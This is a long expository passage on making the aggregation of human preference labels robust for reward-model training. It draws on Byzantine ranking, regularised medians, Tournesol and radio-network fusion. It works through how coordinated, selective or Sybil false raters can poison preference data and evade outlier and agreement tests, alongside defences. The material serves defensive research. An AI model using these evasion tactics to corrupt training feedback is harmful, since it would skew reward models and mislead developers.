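A developer can also keep the labels as choices and use the median inside the ranking algorithm. *Byzantine Spectral Ranking* (Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine, 2022) builds on Rank Centrality, which ranks items using an imaginary random walk among them. From each item, the walker moves to a rival with a probability proportional to how often that rival wins their comparisons. The walker therefore spends more time at better items, and each item's score is the share of time spent there. For example, if A and B are the only items and A wins 75% of their comparisons, the walker spends three-quarters of its time at A.

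In the model, honest voters compare n items according to the Bradley-Terry formula, and an item's weight is the exponential of its score. The algorithm picks pairs to compare at random and assigns voters to each pair before any votes arrive. A voter asked the same question twice gives the same answer, so asking again doesn't help.

The adversary controls all the false voters and knows the true weights, the algorithm, which pairs go to a vote, and how every honest voter voted. An earlier paper by Suh and colleagues assumed that false voters simply reverse the honest probabilities. Datar and colleagues show that Rank Centrality fails even against false voters who always choose the worse item. For some sets of weights, its error stays above a level proportional to the false voters' share, however many votes arrive.

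Their algorithm filters voters separately for each item i:

1. It picks k voters at random and asks each of them to compare i with the same d opponents.
2. It marks each opponent plus or minus and adds up every voter's votes on i with those signs. It does this for all 2ᵈ possible ways of assigning the signs.
3. For each assignment it takes the median of the voters' totals and flags anyone whose total is further from the median than a threshold.
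4. If an assignment flags more voters than chance would explain, the algorithm discards those voters' comparisons of i.
5. When it has done this for every item, it runs Rank Centrality on the remaining votes.

Medians and trimmed means need a real number from each voter, which a total over many comparisons provides and a single choice does not. Giving each opponent a plus or minus sign before adding up the comparisons is meant to catch voters who promote an item against some opponents and run it down against others, which would leave an ordinary total unchanged. There are 1,024 ways to assign signs to 10 opponents, and the number doubles with each further opponent, so a faster version splits the opponents into small groups and checks each group separately.

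Both versions can tolerate any fixed share of false voters below one half, and no algorithm can do better, by much the same two-worlds argument as for other rules. For the fast version, the guarantee requires k, the number of votes on each pair, to be at least about 36 ln(n)/ε², where n is the number of items and the false share is (1 − ε)/2. With 200 items and 30% false voters, that is about 1,200 votes on every pair, while MultiPref has four.

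The guarantee is also of little use at realistic sizes. Suppose the algorithm asks 100 voters to compare an item with 10 others. The proof's threshold is about 24 votes, but no two voters' totals could differ by that much, so the algorithm would flag nobody. Datar and colleagues calculate that the fast version would need over 10²¹ items before it could flag anyone. In their experiments they used a much lower threshold, chosen by hand, which the theorem doesn't cover.

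The new algorithm still worked fairly well. With 200 simulated items and 100 votes per pair, Rank Centrality's ranking was close to random once 30% of voters always chose the worse item. The new algorithm did worst when all the false voters followed one arbitrary fixed order, but even then its error was about half of Rank Centrality's. In a test on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, it had lower error than Rank Centrality for most strategies and most shares of false voters. It improved the order itself only slightly, because five of the kinds were nearly tied.

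The simulation used about a million votes to rank 200 items, with 100 votes on each of roughly 10,500 pairs. A leaderboard of AI models could collect that many. Training data, however, has thousands of prompts and often only two responses to each, so there is no large set of items for the walker to move between. The proof also assumes that all honest voters share the same weights. Honest voters who prefer another kind of sushi have unusual totals too, so the filter may discard them.

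### Twelve votes that move the median from 2 to 9

Now suppose every rater does score each response from 0 to 10. A response on a divisive subject gets a 2 from 55 honest raters and a 9 from the other 45. Twelve false reporters also give it a 9.

| Rule | Honest raters only | With twelve false 9s | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.15 | 5.56 | 0.41 |
| Mean after trimming 10% from each end | 5.06 | 5.58 | 0.52 |
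| Mean after trimming 25% from each end | 4.80 | 5.63 | 0.83 |
| Median | 2 | 9 | 7 |

The false reporters make up 11% of the total, far below the median's breakdown point, so the median is still a score that honest raters gave. But that offers very little protection, because the honest scores cover almost the whole scale. An outlier test wouldn't help, since the twelve false scores are identical to 45 honest ones.

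If the 100 honest raters' scores had instead clustered around 5 with a standard deviation of 1, twelve false scores of 10 would have raised the mean by 0.54 and the median by only 0.15. So whether the mean or the median is the better rule depends on how closely honest raters agree. This varies from prompt to prompt, and a developer often doesn't know it in advance.

The case for the median is also weaker when the scale is bounded. A node can report an energy of 100 or of a million, so one false report can badly distort the mean. A rater on a ten-point scale can't go above 10, and a group that supplies 11% of the scores can move the mean by at most 11% of the scale. If a majority give the same false score, the median equals that score, while the mean still includes the honest ones. This may be why the median did slightly worse than the mean in simulations by Tian and colleagues when four of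 five evaluators marked answers down.

### Giving each voter a fixed maximum pull

Allouah and colleagues set a different goal from a high breakdown point. They want no voter to be able to change any item's score by more than a chosen amount L. The mean and the median both fail this test, most obviously on an item that only one person has scored, where that person's score becomes the result. Their alternative, the quadratically regularised median, is the value of z that minimises

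z²/(2L) + Σ |z − θₙ|

where θₙ is voter n's score. The sum alone would give the ordinary median. The first term works like a spring that pulls the result towards zero. Each voter pulls with a force of 1 towards their own score, however far away it is, and the spring pulls back with a force of z/L. The forces balance when

z = L × (number of voters above z − number below z)

unless z lands exactly on somebody's score. One more voter changes the bracket by at most 1 and therefore changes z by at most L. A group of F false voters can move it by at most F × L.

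Subtracting 5 from every score in the split example makes zero neutral and turns the honest scores into −3 and 4. With L = 0.1, the honest raters give z = 0.1 × (45 − 55) = −1, or 4.0 on the original scale. The twelve false reporters raise z to 0.1 × (57 − 55) = 0.2, or 5.2. This change of 1.2 points is the most that twelve voters can cause. It is much smaller than the median's seven-point change, but still about three times the change in the mean.

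The spring pulls on honest raters as well. If four people all score a response 9, the result is only 5.4, and it takes 40 unanimous raters to reach 9. Raising L to 1 would let four raters reach 9, but twelve false reporters could then move the split example by five points. Allouah and colleagues' full method, which also estimates each rater's scale, is guaranteed to recover unanimous preferences if enough people score every item. For the four-item example with L = 0.1, the guarantee requires more than 1,280 raters per item, though fewer may be enough in practice. Allouah and colleagues conjecture that no rule with a fixed limit on each voter's influence can always recover the view of a mere majority.

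### Tournesol

Tournesol, a public project in which volunteers compare YouTube videos and say which should be recommended more widely, applies these ideas to real judgments. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022) describes the software that has run it since September 2023. According to the paper's 2024 version, the site had over 10,000 active users, 35,000 videos and 190,000 comparisons, so the average video appeared in about 11 comparisons. The software fits a generalised Bradley-Terry model to each user's comparisons, puts the users on a common scale, and combines their scores with L set to 0.1.

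Limiting each account's pull would be little use against someone with a thousand accounts. Tournesol gives full trust to users with email addresses from organisations that don't hand them out freely, and some trust to people whom trusted users vouch for. Everyone else still gets a vote, but the software limits the extra voting power this creates on any video to 2 votes plus a tenth of the trusted total. On a video with 30 fully trusted public raters, fake accounts would have at most 5 votes between them, however many there were, and could move the score by at most 0.5.

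The final score isn't a median but a regularised 20% quantile, roughly the score that four-fifths of users would match or exceed. Hoang and colleagues chose it to favour videos that nearly everyone considers good over videos that half the users love and half hate. To get this quantile, users who score a video below the current result must pull four times as hard as those who score it above. (The printed formula has these two strengths the wrong way round.)

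With the same L, this choice keeps the response in the split example at 2, with or without the twelve false 9s. It also makes attacks on good videos easier. Suppose 90 users score a video 9 and 10 score it 2, which gives a result of 6.25. Twelve false reporters who score it 2 would lower the result to 5.05, while twelve who score it 9 would raise it only to 6.55.

### When exaggeration pays

The false reporters so far have wanted to mislead, but an honest rater can also have a reason to misreport if the rule rewards exaggeration. Suppose five people rate a response and the developer takes the mean. Four of them give it 3, 4, 6 and 7. The fifth thinks it deserves a 7 and wants the result to be as close to 7 as possible. An honest 7 produces a mean of 5.4, but a 10 produces 6, so exaggerating works better. If everyone reasons like this, the scores bunch at the two ends of the scale, and the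 mean mostly reflects how many raters chose each end.

With a median, the result is 6 whether the fifth rater reports an honest 7 or a 10, and a report below 6 could only lower it. The fifth rater therefore gains nothing from a false score, nor does any other rater who wants the result close to their own view. A trimmed mean only partly removes the incentive to exaggerate. If the developer drops the highest and lowest scores, a rater who believes in 6.5 can still raise the result from 5.5 to 5.67 by reporting 7.

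The regularised median shares this property for a single item, because a voter above the result pulls equally hard from any distance. Tournesol's deployed version weakens it slightly. To allow for uncertainty about a user's score, it lets the pull grow with distance. If the uncertainty is 1, a score one point above the result pulls with 71% of full strength, and a score three points above pulls with 95%. Users with uncertain scores therefore gain a little by exaggerating. A rater's scores for one item also help set the scale for the others, and Allouah and colleagues leave the incentives of the whole system as an open question. *Tournesol* (2021), an early description of the project, stressed the need for learning methods that don't reward strategic answers.

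Raters can still exaggerate with preference labels when they judge several pairs, although a single choice leaves no room for it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) reviews work showing that reward-model training behaves like a Borda count, an election method in which a candidate scores a point each time a voter ranks it above another candidate. Voters can easily manipulate a Borda count by ranking a strong rival to their favorite below a candidate that nobody wants.

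Suppose 100 raters compare three responses, A, B and C, in every pairing. All of them can see that C is the worst, but 55 prefer A to B and 45 prefer B to A. If everyone is honest, A wins 155 comparisons and B wins 145, and a Bradley-Terry fit puts A ahead by 0.2 points. Now suppose the 45 who prefer B also claim that C is better than A. They have lied about only one pair, but A's wins fall to 110 while B's stay at 145. The fit now puts B ahead by about 0.5 points, and training would push the language model towards the response that most raters liked less.

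Taking a majority vote on each pair before ranking would defeat this trick, because A still beats both B and C by 55 to 45, but it wouldn't defeat every trick. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, a classical result that An and Du build on, shows that with three or more options and no restriction on people's rankings, every deterministic rule that lets any option win either sometimes rewards strategic voting or lets one person decide. The median avoids both problems only because the options lie along a line and each rater wants the result near one point on it.

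Removing the motive to exaggerate also doesn't deter a rater who wants a company's response to score as high as possible. That rater's ideal result is 10, so reporting 10 is already the best strategy under a median. A median can keep honest raters from exaggerating, but the company's agents will report 10 under either rule. How far they move the result depends on how many of them there are and how closely the honest raters agree.

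## What changes when false reporters coordinate or adapt?

Most trust and outlier rules look for a reporter whose reports differ from the group's. False reporters who coordinate can avoid standing out individually by giving similar reports, and those who adapt can report honestly until lying would benefit them. Colluders agree with each other more often than independent raters would, which can help reveal them. But honest raters who share training or tools also agree more often, so this pattern is harder to interpret in preference labelling than in radio.

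### What attackers know and when they lie

In their 2015 survey, Zhang and colleagues call an attacker independent if it knows only what its own receiver picks up. A dependent attacker also has other information, such as the fusion rule, the defence in use or the readings of other nodes. Attackers also differ in when they lie. Some lie at a fixed rate, in every time slot or in a random share of them. Others lie selectively, only when the situation favours it.

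Research has concentrated on the easiest case, in which a minority of independent attackers lie to a central aggregator at a fixed rate. Zhang and colleagues list about 40 papers on this case, nine on dependent attackers who lie at a fixed rate, and seven on dependent attackers who lie selectively.

A selective liar can do the same damage as a constant one while keeping a much better accuracy record. Suppose four honest raters, each right 75% of the time, and an equally able liar decide a comparison by majority vote. The liar's vote matters only when the other four split two against two, which happens on 21% of comparisons. A liar who reverses every judgment is right 25% of the time. A liar who can see the other votes and reverses only the judgments that would break a tie changes the same results but is right 64% of the time. The log-odds rule would reverse the constant liar's votes but count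 the selective liar's votes as cast.

This trick requires seeing the other votes first. A radio node can eavesdrop on its neighbours, but a rater normally submits a label without seeing anyone else's.

Zhang and colleagues rate two kinds of defence as ineffective against dependent attackers. One compares each node with the combined decision, and the other compares it with the mean or a more robust measure of the centre. Attackers who coordinate their reports pull the decision or the centre towards those reports, so each attacker looks less unusual.

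Removing suspects one at a time has a similar weakness. The onion-peeling method calculates how likely each node is to be reporting falsely, excludes the most suspicious one, and repeats until no node exceeds a threshold. At each step it can only remove a node that stands out, and false nodes that coordinate their reports make each other look more believable.

### Raters who agree too often

In the earlier two-camp example, independent raters who were each right 75% of the time agreed on 62.5% of comparisons if both were honest, and 37.5% if one reversed every judgment. Two colluders who always give the same answer agree on 100%. Both very high and very low agreement are therefore warning signs.

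In 2010, Li and Han published a radio test that looks for both. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the test measures how far a node's reports are from each other node's and sorts these distances from smallest to largest. It then compares the values at two fixed places in the list with two thresholds.

For raters, the distance could be the share of comparisons on which two people disagree. Suppose seven honest raters and three colluders judge the same comparisons. Each honest rater disagrees with every other honest rater on 37.5% of them, while the colluders always agree with one another, so each has two neighbours at a distance of zero. A test that flags anyone whose second-nearest neighbour is closer than 20% catches all three colluders. It would miss a group of two, because the second-nearest neighbour of each would be an honest rater. A second test that flags anyone whose fifth-nearest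 neighbour is further away than 50% would catch a lone liar who reverses every judgment.

The 2011 method that compares nodes with known honest behaviour also uses pairs. It records how often a node reports "busy", how often it and another node both report "busy", and how often both report "idle". For the two joint figures, it uses whichever partner gives the closest match to an honest pair. This seems to leave a gap. Two colluders could invent an imaginary channel that is busy as often as the real one, and each report what an honest node would have sensed on it. All three figures would then look perfectly honest, although the reports would contain no information about the real channel. (This follows from the formula and is not a published attack.)

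Colluders can also escape an agreement test by disagreeing on purpose, but this reduces their influence. To lower their agreement with one another from 100% to 62.5%, each must vote against the plan on a random quarter of comparisons. Three-quarters of their votes then support the plan and one-quarter oppose it, which halves their net effect. The test therefore limits the damage even when the colluders know about it.

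Colluders can avoid detection more easily by lying on a single topic. If they judge 95% of comparisons honestly and independently and always agree on the other 5%, their overall agreement is 64.4%. A developer would need about 2,700 shared comparisons to distinguish that, with reasonable confidence, from the 62.5% expected of honest, independent raters.

Most pairs of raters share few comparisons. If MultiPref had assigned its work at random, two average raters would have shared only two or three. Its 227 raters also form 25,651 pairs, so some honest pairs will look suspicious by chance. If every pair shared 20 comparisons, about two honest pairs would agree on all of them. With 30, the chance that even one honest pair would do so is about 2%.

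A developer could get this overlap by giving all 227 raters the same 30 comparisons. That would take 6,810 labels, equal to 16% of the dataset, and nobody would have to know the right answers. It would expose colluders who always agree, provided they couldn't tell which comparisons were shared.

### Why honest raters agree

Radio engineers can often predict how similar honest nodes' reports should be. Sensors close together should receive similar signals, so some defences compare the similarity of two nodes' reports with the distance between them. There is no such baseline for raters, and several ordinary features of labelling work would make honest raters agree more. This last point is inferred from how the work is organised, not from published measurements.

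Raters with the same training and guidelines will make the same choices wherever the guidelines are explicit, including the same mistakes where the guidelines are wrong. Tired raters may all default to the longer response. Some may paste the comparison into the same AI assistant and copy its answer. People who share values will also agree, even without a common tool or instruction.

Suppose two honest raters copy the same assistant on the harder half of their comparisons and judge the rest independently. If they and the assistant are each right 75% of the time on both halves, the raters agree on 81% of comparisons. Two raters who work independently and are each right 90% of the time agree on 82%. Two colluders who each depart independently from their agreed answer on about one comparison in nine agree on 80%. A developer who has only the agreement rates cannot tell these pairs apart.

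For some purposes the motive doesn't matter. Raters who repeat each other's mistakes provide less evidence than their number suggests, whether or not they mean well. A standard approximation in statistics is that k reports whose errors have correlation r are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1) r)

independent reports. The raters who share an assistant have an error correlation of 0.5, so ten of them are worth about 1.8 independent raters. Ten perfect colluders have a correlation of 1 and are worth one. A developer could discount each group accordingly without accusing anyone. But the correlation has to be between errors, and estimating it requires some idea of each rater's accuracy. A discount based on raw agreement would penalise the two excellent raters too.

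### One person with many accounts

One person who runs ten accounts can coordinate their reports perfectly without communicating with anyone. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack. An aggregator that receives only the reports can't distinguish it from ten people following an agreed plan.

Yang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Reliable LLM Evaluation*, simulated such a group using test scores, not preference labels. They took 100 scores that one language model had earned on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and replaced between 10% and 50% of them with the same inflated score. They then removed outliers with a filter based on the median. With 10% of the scores replaced, the filtered result rose from 71.90 to 72.70, enough to overtake a rival model at 72.46. With 50% replaced, the filter kept all 50 false scores and only ten honest ones, so 83.3% of the remaining scores were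 false.

A median-based filter can fail in this way when half the scores are identical and higher than every honest score. The median then lies halfway between the false score and the highest honest one. The filter's unit is the median distance from that midpoint, which is half the gap between those two scores, so a lower honest score can easily look like an outlier. As the number of false reports grew, the result moved further from the truth while its confidence interval narrowed, so a developer who took a narrow interval as a sign of quality would have put the most trust in the most corrupted result.

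In the evaluation system Yang and colleagues propose, each person locks in a scrambled version of their score before any scores become visible. This stops people from copying, but colluders can still submit a score they agreed on beforehand. The system also requires a deposit to take part, which makes extra accounts expensive. Yang and colleagues conclude that an aggregator needs to check reports against something other than each other.

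In preference data, two accounts run by one person may never judge the same comparison, so there may be no agreement rate to calculate. A developer would have to look for links outside the labels, such as payment details or identity documents. An employer can ask for these much more easily than the operator of a free chat application can. Even so, some contractors whom Scale AI caught returned using a VPN.

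### Spreading a question across a crowd

Vempaty and colleagues take a different approach that needs no record of who is reliable. They arrange the questions so that a limited number of wrong answers cannot change the result. The idea comes from error-correcting codes, which add redundancy to a message so that a receiver can recover it after some bits have changed.

In one example, workers help classify a dog as one of four breeds. Most people can't name the breed, but they can say whether the dog is small or has a snub nose. The yes-or-no answers form a table with a row for each breed and a column for each question, and each worker gets the question in one column.

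| Breed | Small? | Snub nose? | Pekingese or Saluki? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pekingese | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mastiff | No | Yes | No |
| Maltese | Yes | No | No |
| Saluki | No | No | Yes |

The aggregator counts how many of the workers' answers conflict with each breed's row (the Hamming distance) and picks the breed with the fewest conflicts, breaking ties at random. A missing answer affects every breed equally, so it does no harm.

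Vempaty and colleagues used a computer search to find a good code for ten workers and four classes. For the dogs, it gives three workers the size question, four the nose question and three the question in the last column. Any two breeds then differ in at least six of the ten answers, so two wrong answers can never change the result and three can at worst produce a tie. If five workers judged size, five judged the nose and a majority decided each question, three wrong answers on one question would be enough to get the breed wrong.

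This protection covers lies as well as mistakes, but four colluders who are assigned the right questions can get a Pekingese classified as a Mastiff. The question in the last column, "Is it a Pekingese or a Saluki?", is also hardly easier than naming the breed, which weakens the claim that the questions are simple.

Vempaty and colleagues analyse three kinds of crowd. In the simplest, workers are independent and their reliabilities come from a common distribution, such as a mix of "hammers", who are always right, and "spammers", who guess. The expected error then depends only on the crowd's average reliability. In simulations with ten workers and four classes, the code did slightly better than majority voting, and its advantage generally grew with more workers and classes. When the crowd was reliable, a randomly chosen code could do much worse than the optimised one.

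The next model pairs workers, who either share a reward based on their average performance or compete for the whole reward. Vempaty and colleagues represent this pairing as a correlation between the partners' reliabilities, and find that a positive correlation increases errors while a negative one reduces them.

For example, suppose workers are paired, and each is equally likely to be careful or careless. Careful workers are always right, and careless workers are right half the time. If partners are always of the same type, both get a two-way question wrong 12.5% of the time. If their types are independent, this happens 6.25% of the time. If exactly one partner in each pair is careful, they are never both wrong.

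The model of common information sources comes closest to describing honest raters who agree too often. Each worker belongs to a hidden group that relies on one source, whose reliability affects everyone in the group. Vempaty and colleagues cite the premature obituary of Steve Jobs as an error that spread this way. In their simulations, errors increased as workers depended on fewer sources, and the code lost much of its lead over majority voting. Varying the questions helps little if everyone has made the same mistake. If all ten workers mistake a Maltese for a Pekingese, their answers fit the Pekingese row perfectly.

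The only test on real workers was inconclusive. It used six sets of ratings from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. In each set, ten workers had scored 100 texts for one emotion, such as fear or joy. The code made fewer errors than majority voting on three sets, more on two and the same number on one. Both methods had an average error rate of 38.3% across the six sets. The workers had given scores from 0 to 100, so the test couldn't show whether people answer yes-or-no questions more reliably.

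The method adds nothing for ordinary preference labels. A choice between two responses has only two classes, so every useful column represents the same question, perhaps with the answers swapped, and picking the closest row is the same as taking a majority vote. The method could be more useful when raters sort responses into several categories, such as which of eight rules a response breaks.

### Building trust and then spending it

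Colluders can use their shared knowledge to look better than honest reporters. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *When Attackers Meet AI*, point out that malicious nodes can pool their readings whenever they aren't attacking, correct one another's random mistakes, and so match the network's decisions more closely. (Pooling also reduces the share of liars needed to blind the aggregator.)

Coordination could have a large effect among raters. Five people who are each right 75% of the time become right 90% of the time if they all submit their majority answer. The log-odds rule would then give each of them a weight of 2.2, twice that of an equally able rater who works alone. If they later lie together, their combined weight of 10.8 exceeds the 9.9 of nine honest raters, so they can outvote a unanimous majority while making up only 36% of the raters. An agreement test would expose them if they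 had enough comparisons in common, because they always give identical answers.

Zhang and colleagues also describe attackers that estimate how suspicious they look to the aggregator, lie until the suspicion passes a limit, then report honestly until it has fallen again. A rater can do something similar without any calculation. The earlier rater who lies on ten of 184 labels, all about one company, would fall from 75% accuracy to about 72%. Their weight would fall from 1.10 to 0.96, so they could target that company and lose only about an eighth of their influence.

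A developer could count only recent labels, so that an old record of good work no longer helps a rater. But an accuracy estimate from the last 20 labels has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so this would also penalize many honest raters whose recent accuracy was low by chance.

### A game between the aggregator and the liars

An aggregator that expects false reporters to always lie can reverse their reports and use them, and false reporters who know this will change their behaviour. Abrardo, Barni and colleagues (2015), in *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Optimum Decision Fusion in the Presence of Byzantines*, treat the problem as a game in which the aggregator and the false reporters each have to anticipate what the other will do.

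In the simulations, 20 nodes report on several time slots, and an honest report is wrong 10% of the time. The aggregator considers every possible sequence of busy and idle slots, together with every possible set of false nodes, and chooses the sequence that best explains all the reports. This calculation requires a value for how often false nodes reverse their readings. The false nodes choose the actual rate and the aggregator chooses the rate it assumes, each without knowing the other's choice. The solution is an equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its choice alone.

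If the aggregator knows that exactly six nodes are false, those nodes do best by reversing half their readings at random. Their reports then contain no information, whereas constant lies would help an aggregator that had identified the liars. With eight false nodes and four slots, they should choose constant lying 82% of the time and random reversal the other 18%. With ten slots, they should choose random reversal 92% of the time, because a longer record makes constant liars easier to find.

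The table shows the percentage of wrong decisions at equilibrium. The middle method removes nodes that often disagree with the combined decision.

| False nodes among 20 | Slots judged together | Majority vote | Remove suspects | Game-based rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 8 | 4 | 12.5 | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Exactly 8 | 10 | 12.6 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| Exactly 9 | 4 | 27.9 | 18.6 | 5.5 |
| Exactly 9 | 10 | 27.9 | 7.0 | 0.16 |
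| Each node false with 40% probability | 4 | 23.9 | 21.1 | 19.2 |
| Each node false with 40% probability | 10 | 23.9 | 19.3 | 18.7 |

The game-based rule does extremely well when false nodes are certain to be a minority. It helps much less when each node has an independent 40% chance of being false, and the two-worlds argument accounts for nearly all of the difference. In the second case, more than ten of the 20 nodes are false 12.8% of the time, and exactly ten are 11.7% of the time. If constant liars always cause an error when they outnumber the honest nodes, and do so half the time when the numbers are equal, the error rate is 18.6%, almost exactly what Abrardo and colleagues report for ten slots.

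The game's exact rule is impractical for preference labels because the number of sequences doubles with every slot, from 16 for four slots to 1,024 for ten, so it could not handle a rater's 184 comparisons. Dawid and Skene's method avoids this search and also reverses the labels of consistent liars, but it does not account for how they might respond.

False nodes in the game also have a different goal from a rater who wants to promote a company. The nodes want as many wrong decisions as possible, so random noise is a sensible fallback for them, but the rater gains nothing from noise. If constant lying becomes too easy to detect, the rater would do better to lie only about the company. The game doesn't allow this, because every false node lies at the same rate in every slot.

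### Limiting what any small group can change

Another response is to accept that some liars will go undetected and limit what they can achieve. Luo and colleagues define a group's influence as the share of its possible reports that would flip the aggregator's decision. Their defence caps each group's influence and reduces the weight of any group that exceeds the cap.

The ceiling rises with the size of the group. In one tested setting with 20 nodes, it is about 1% for a single node, 5% for a group of four, 27% for eight and 50% for ten. It falls for groups whose recent signals look different from their earlier ones, whether because of manipulation or a change in conditions.

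In experiments with recorded television signals, this defence reduced disruption by up to 80%, and by 78% on average, when attackers had learned to predict the aggregator's decisions. It caused slightly more errors when nobody was lying. Checking only groups of up to four nodes gave almost the full benefit, and with 20 nodes this cuts the number of groups from more than a million to 6,195.

An influence ceiling is attractive for human feedback because a developer can apply it without identifying the liars or explaining why they agree. It would have to apply to the trained reward model rather than to single labels, because a rater who is the only judge of a comparison fully determines its label. To measure a group's influence, a developer could retrain the model without that group's labels and check how much its scores on each topic changed.

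With 227 raters there are about 110 million groups of up to four, so the developer would have to choose which ones to test. Good candidates would be groups whose members agree unusually often or opened their accounts in the same week. The ceiling would also need exceptions, because three doctors who label most of the medical comparisons should have a large influence on the medical scores.

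## Can a rule tell a false report from honest disagreement?

A rule that uses only the labels can't tell honest disagreement with the majority from lying, because both can produce the same record. Radio engineers faced a similar problem in networks spread across hills and cities, where honest nodes receive different signals. They dealt with much of it by using each node's location to predict which honest reports should differ. Nothing known about raters predicts their disagreements nearly as well. A developer can protect minorities by combining each group's answers separately, but very few false reporters can then control a small group's result.

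### Honest nodes with poor reception

Most of the trust and outlier rules described so far were designed for what Zhang and colleagues call homogeneous sensing, in which every honest node receives roughly the same signal and can serve as a reference for the others. That assumption is reasonable in a small, open area. Across a larger one, hills, buildings and distance give honest nodes different signals, which makes the sensing heterogeneous. A node behind a hill that truthfully reports silence while the rest report a transmission loses trust each time. Jana, Zeng and colleagues (2013), in *Trusted Collaborative Spectrum Sensing for Mobile Cognitive Radio Networks*, complain that trust rules "over penalize honest users" in such places.

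In *Reputation Aware Collaborative Spectrum Sensing for Mobile Cognitive Radio Networks*, Amjad, Aslam and Zou point out that existing defences can't be used when a transmitter reaches only a small part of the network, because the few nodes close enough to detect it would appear to be reporting falsely.

One remedy is to estimate a node's ability separately from its honesty. *Decoupling Trust and Wireless Channel Induced Effects on Collaborative Sensing Attacks* (Cai, Cui and colleagues) illustrates the need for this with an honest user called Jack, whose reception is poor. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Jack's node detects only 40% of transmissions, has the usual false-alarm rate of 10%, and senses a channel that is busy half the time. Its reports match a correct decision in 65% of slots. A well-placed node with Pd = 0.8 that reverses two readings in seven also matches in 65%. If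 the best node matches in 85%, the credit rule gives both Jack's node and the lying node a weight of 0.47 after 100 slots.

Cai and colleagues' system works out each node's ability from its signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of how far the signal stands out from the noise. It then treats the chance of a match as ability multiplied by trust, and looks for the trust value that best explains the node's last 18 reports. With enough reports, Jack's trust would come out at 1 and the liar's at about 0.76. (These values require taking the ability figure for the channel state that the network decided on. The printed formula uses the node's own report instead, probably by mistake, and would give Jack 0.75 and the liar 0.76.)

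The fusion centre next removes nodes with low trust, then nodes with low ability, and takes a majority vote of the rest. Jack therefore remains trusted but has no vote until his reception improves.

In simulations with 40 nodes, this system detected the licensee up to 36% better than earlier schemes when false nodes always reported "idle". That attack did more damage than always reporting "busy", probably because honest nodes with poor reception already make the same mistake. The system still treats the network's decision as the truth, so it fails when about half of the nodes are false.

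Each node reports its own signal-to-noise ratio and could lie about that too, but it would gain little. A node that claims better reception than it has loses more trust when it makes errors, and one that claims worse reception loses its vote.

### Dividing the map into cells

Jana and colleagues also keep two scores, one for how reliable a location is and one for whether a node is malicious. Their nodes move, and in simulations this movement helped train both scores. This makes sense because if every node misses the signal at one location, the location is probably the cause, whereas a node that is wrong wherever it goes is suspect. With false alarms held at 5%, their method tripled the detection rate for malicious users and improved detection of the licensee by 20%.

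On open ground, a formula can predict the signal power each node should receive. If power falls with the cube of distance, for example, a node twice as far from the transmitter should receive one-eighth as much. Obstacles make such formulas inaccurate, so engineers divide the area into cells small enough for the honest nodes in each one to agree. Zhang and colleagues note that honest reports are more alike in a smaller cell, but there are fewer of them, so the cell's estimate is less certain.

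*Secure Collaborative Sensing for Crowdsourcing Spectrum Data in White Space Networks* (Fatemieh, Chandra and Gunter, 2010) divides a region into square cells. Its method first looks for outliers inside each cell, then compares neighbouring cells to find any in which many nodes are malicious. In simulations, the method could nullify up to 41% of the attackers in a region in the worst case, and all of them in many other cases.

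The second step is needed because attackers can gather in one place. Suppose 400 nodes are spread evenly over 20 cells, 20 to a cell, and 40 of them are false. Two false nodes in each cell are easily outvoted, but if 33 of them gather in three cells, 11 in each, they have a majority in all three. However, a cell that reports silence while every neighbour reports a strong signal is suspicious unless the map shows a hill that explains it.

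The fusion centre can therefore use location to judge which nodes should agree and roughly how much neighbouring cells should differ. It can also accept different answers as correct in different cells, since a weak transmitter can make a channel busy in one cell but not in another.

### The dissenter and the liar

Suppose a developer applies the credit rule to three raters who each judge 100 comparisons. Each rater gains or loses one point per comparison, and the allowance is 5. The typical rater matches the consensus on 90% of comparisons and has the highest credit in the group.

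The honest dissenter belongs to a minority with different values. This rater matches the consensus 90% of the time on 70 ordinary comparisons but only 10% of the time on 30 contested ones. The liar reports honestly on 95 comparisons and reports the opposite of their judgment on the other five, which are all about one company. The numbers are invented, and the results are expected values.

| Rater | Matches with consensus | Credit | Credit weight | Log-odds weight |
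|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 90 | 80 | 1 | 2.20 |
| Honest dissenter | 66 | 32 | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| Liar | 86 | 72 | 0.91 | 1.82 |

The dissenter's weight is (32 + 5)/(80 + 5), or 0.44, and the liar's is (72 + 5)/(80 + 5), or 0.91. The rule gives the liar more than twice the influence of the honest dissenter. The log-odds rule penalizes the dissenter even more, giving the dissenter 30% of a typical rater's weight and the liar 83%.

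If every rater is honest and 30% share the dissenter's views, the credit rule cuts that group's share of total influence to 16%, even on ordinary comparisons, where they rate as well as anyone else. On contested comparisons, equal weights would give the majority's preferred response 66% of the vote and a Bradley-Terry lead of 0.66 points. Credit weights raise these figures to 77% and 1.23 points, so the reward model would overstate the majority's lead by almost a factor of two.

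A developer could keep a separate record for each topic. This would restore the dissenter's full weight on ordinary comparisons, but on the contested topic their credit would be −24 and their weight zero. The log-odds rule would instead give them a weight of −2.20 on that topic, so each of their sincere votes for one response would count as strong evidence for the other.

Separate records would help against the liar if the developer happened to pick out the right five comparisons, where the liar's weight would be about 0.11. But an honest rater who disagreed with everyone else about that company would have the same record and get the same weight. No formula that uses only the raters' labels can distinguish the two.

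### How often do honest raters disagree?

Disagreements like the dissenter's 30 contested comparisons matter more if they are common, and several datasets suggest that they are. It is harder to show why people disagree.

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) studied HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 social media posts. Three people labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. The raters disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. On 42.6% of the disputed test posts, they were split only between "hateful" and "offensive", so they disagreed about how bad the post was.

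The raters had also highlighted the words behind their choices. On posts split between the two harmful labels, two raters' highlights overlapped about as much when they chose different labels (0.59 on average, where 1 means identical) as when they agreed (0.57). Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words and still chose different labels. Careless reading is therefore an unlikely explanation for many of the splits, but lying is still possible, because a liar who had read the post would highlight the same words.

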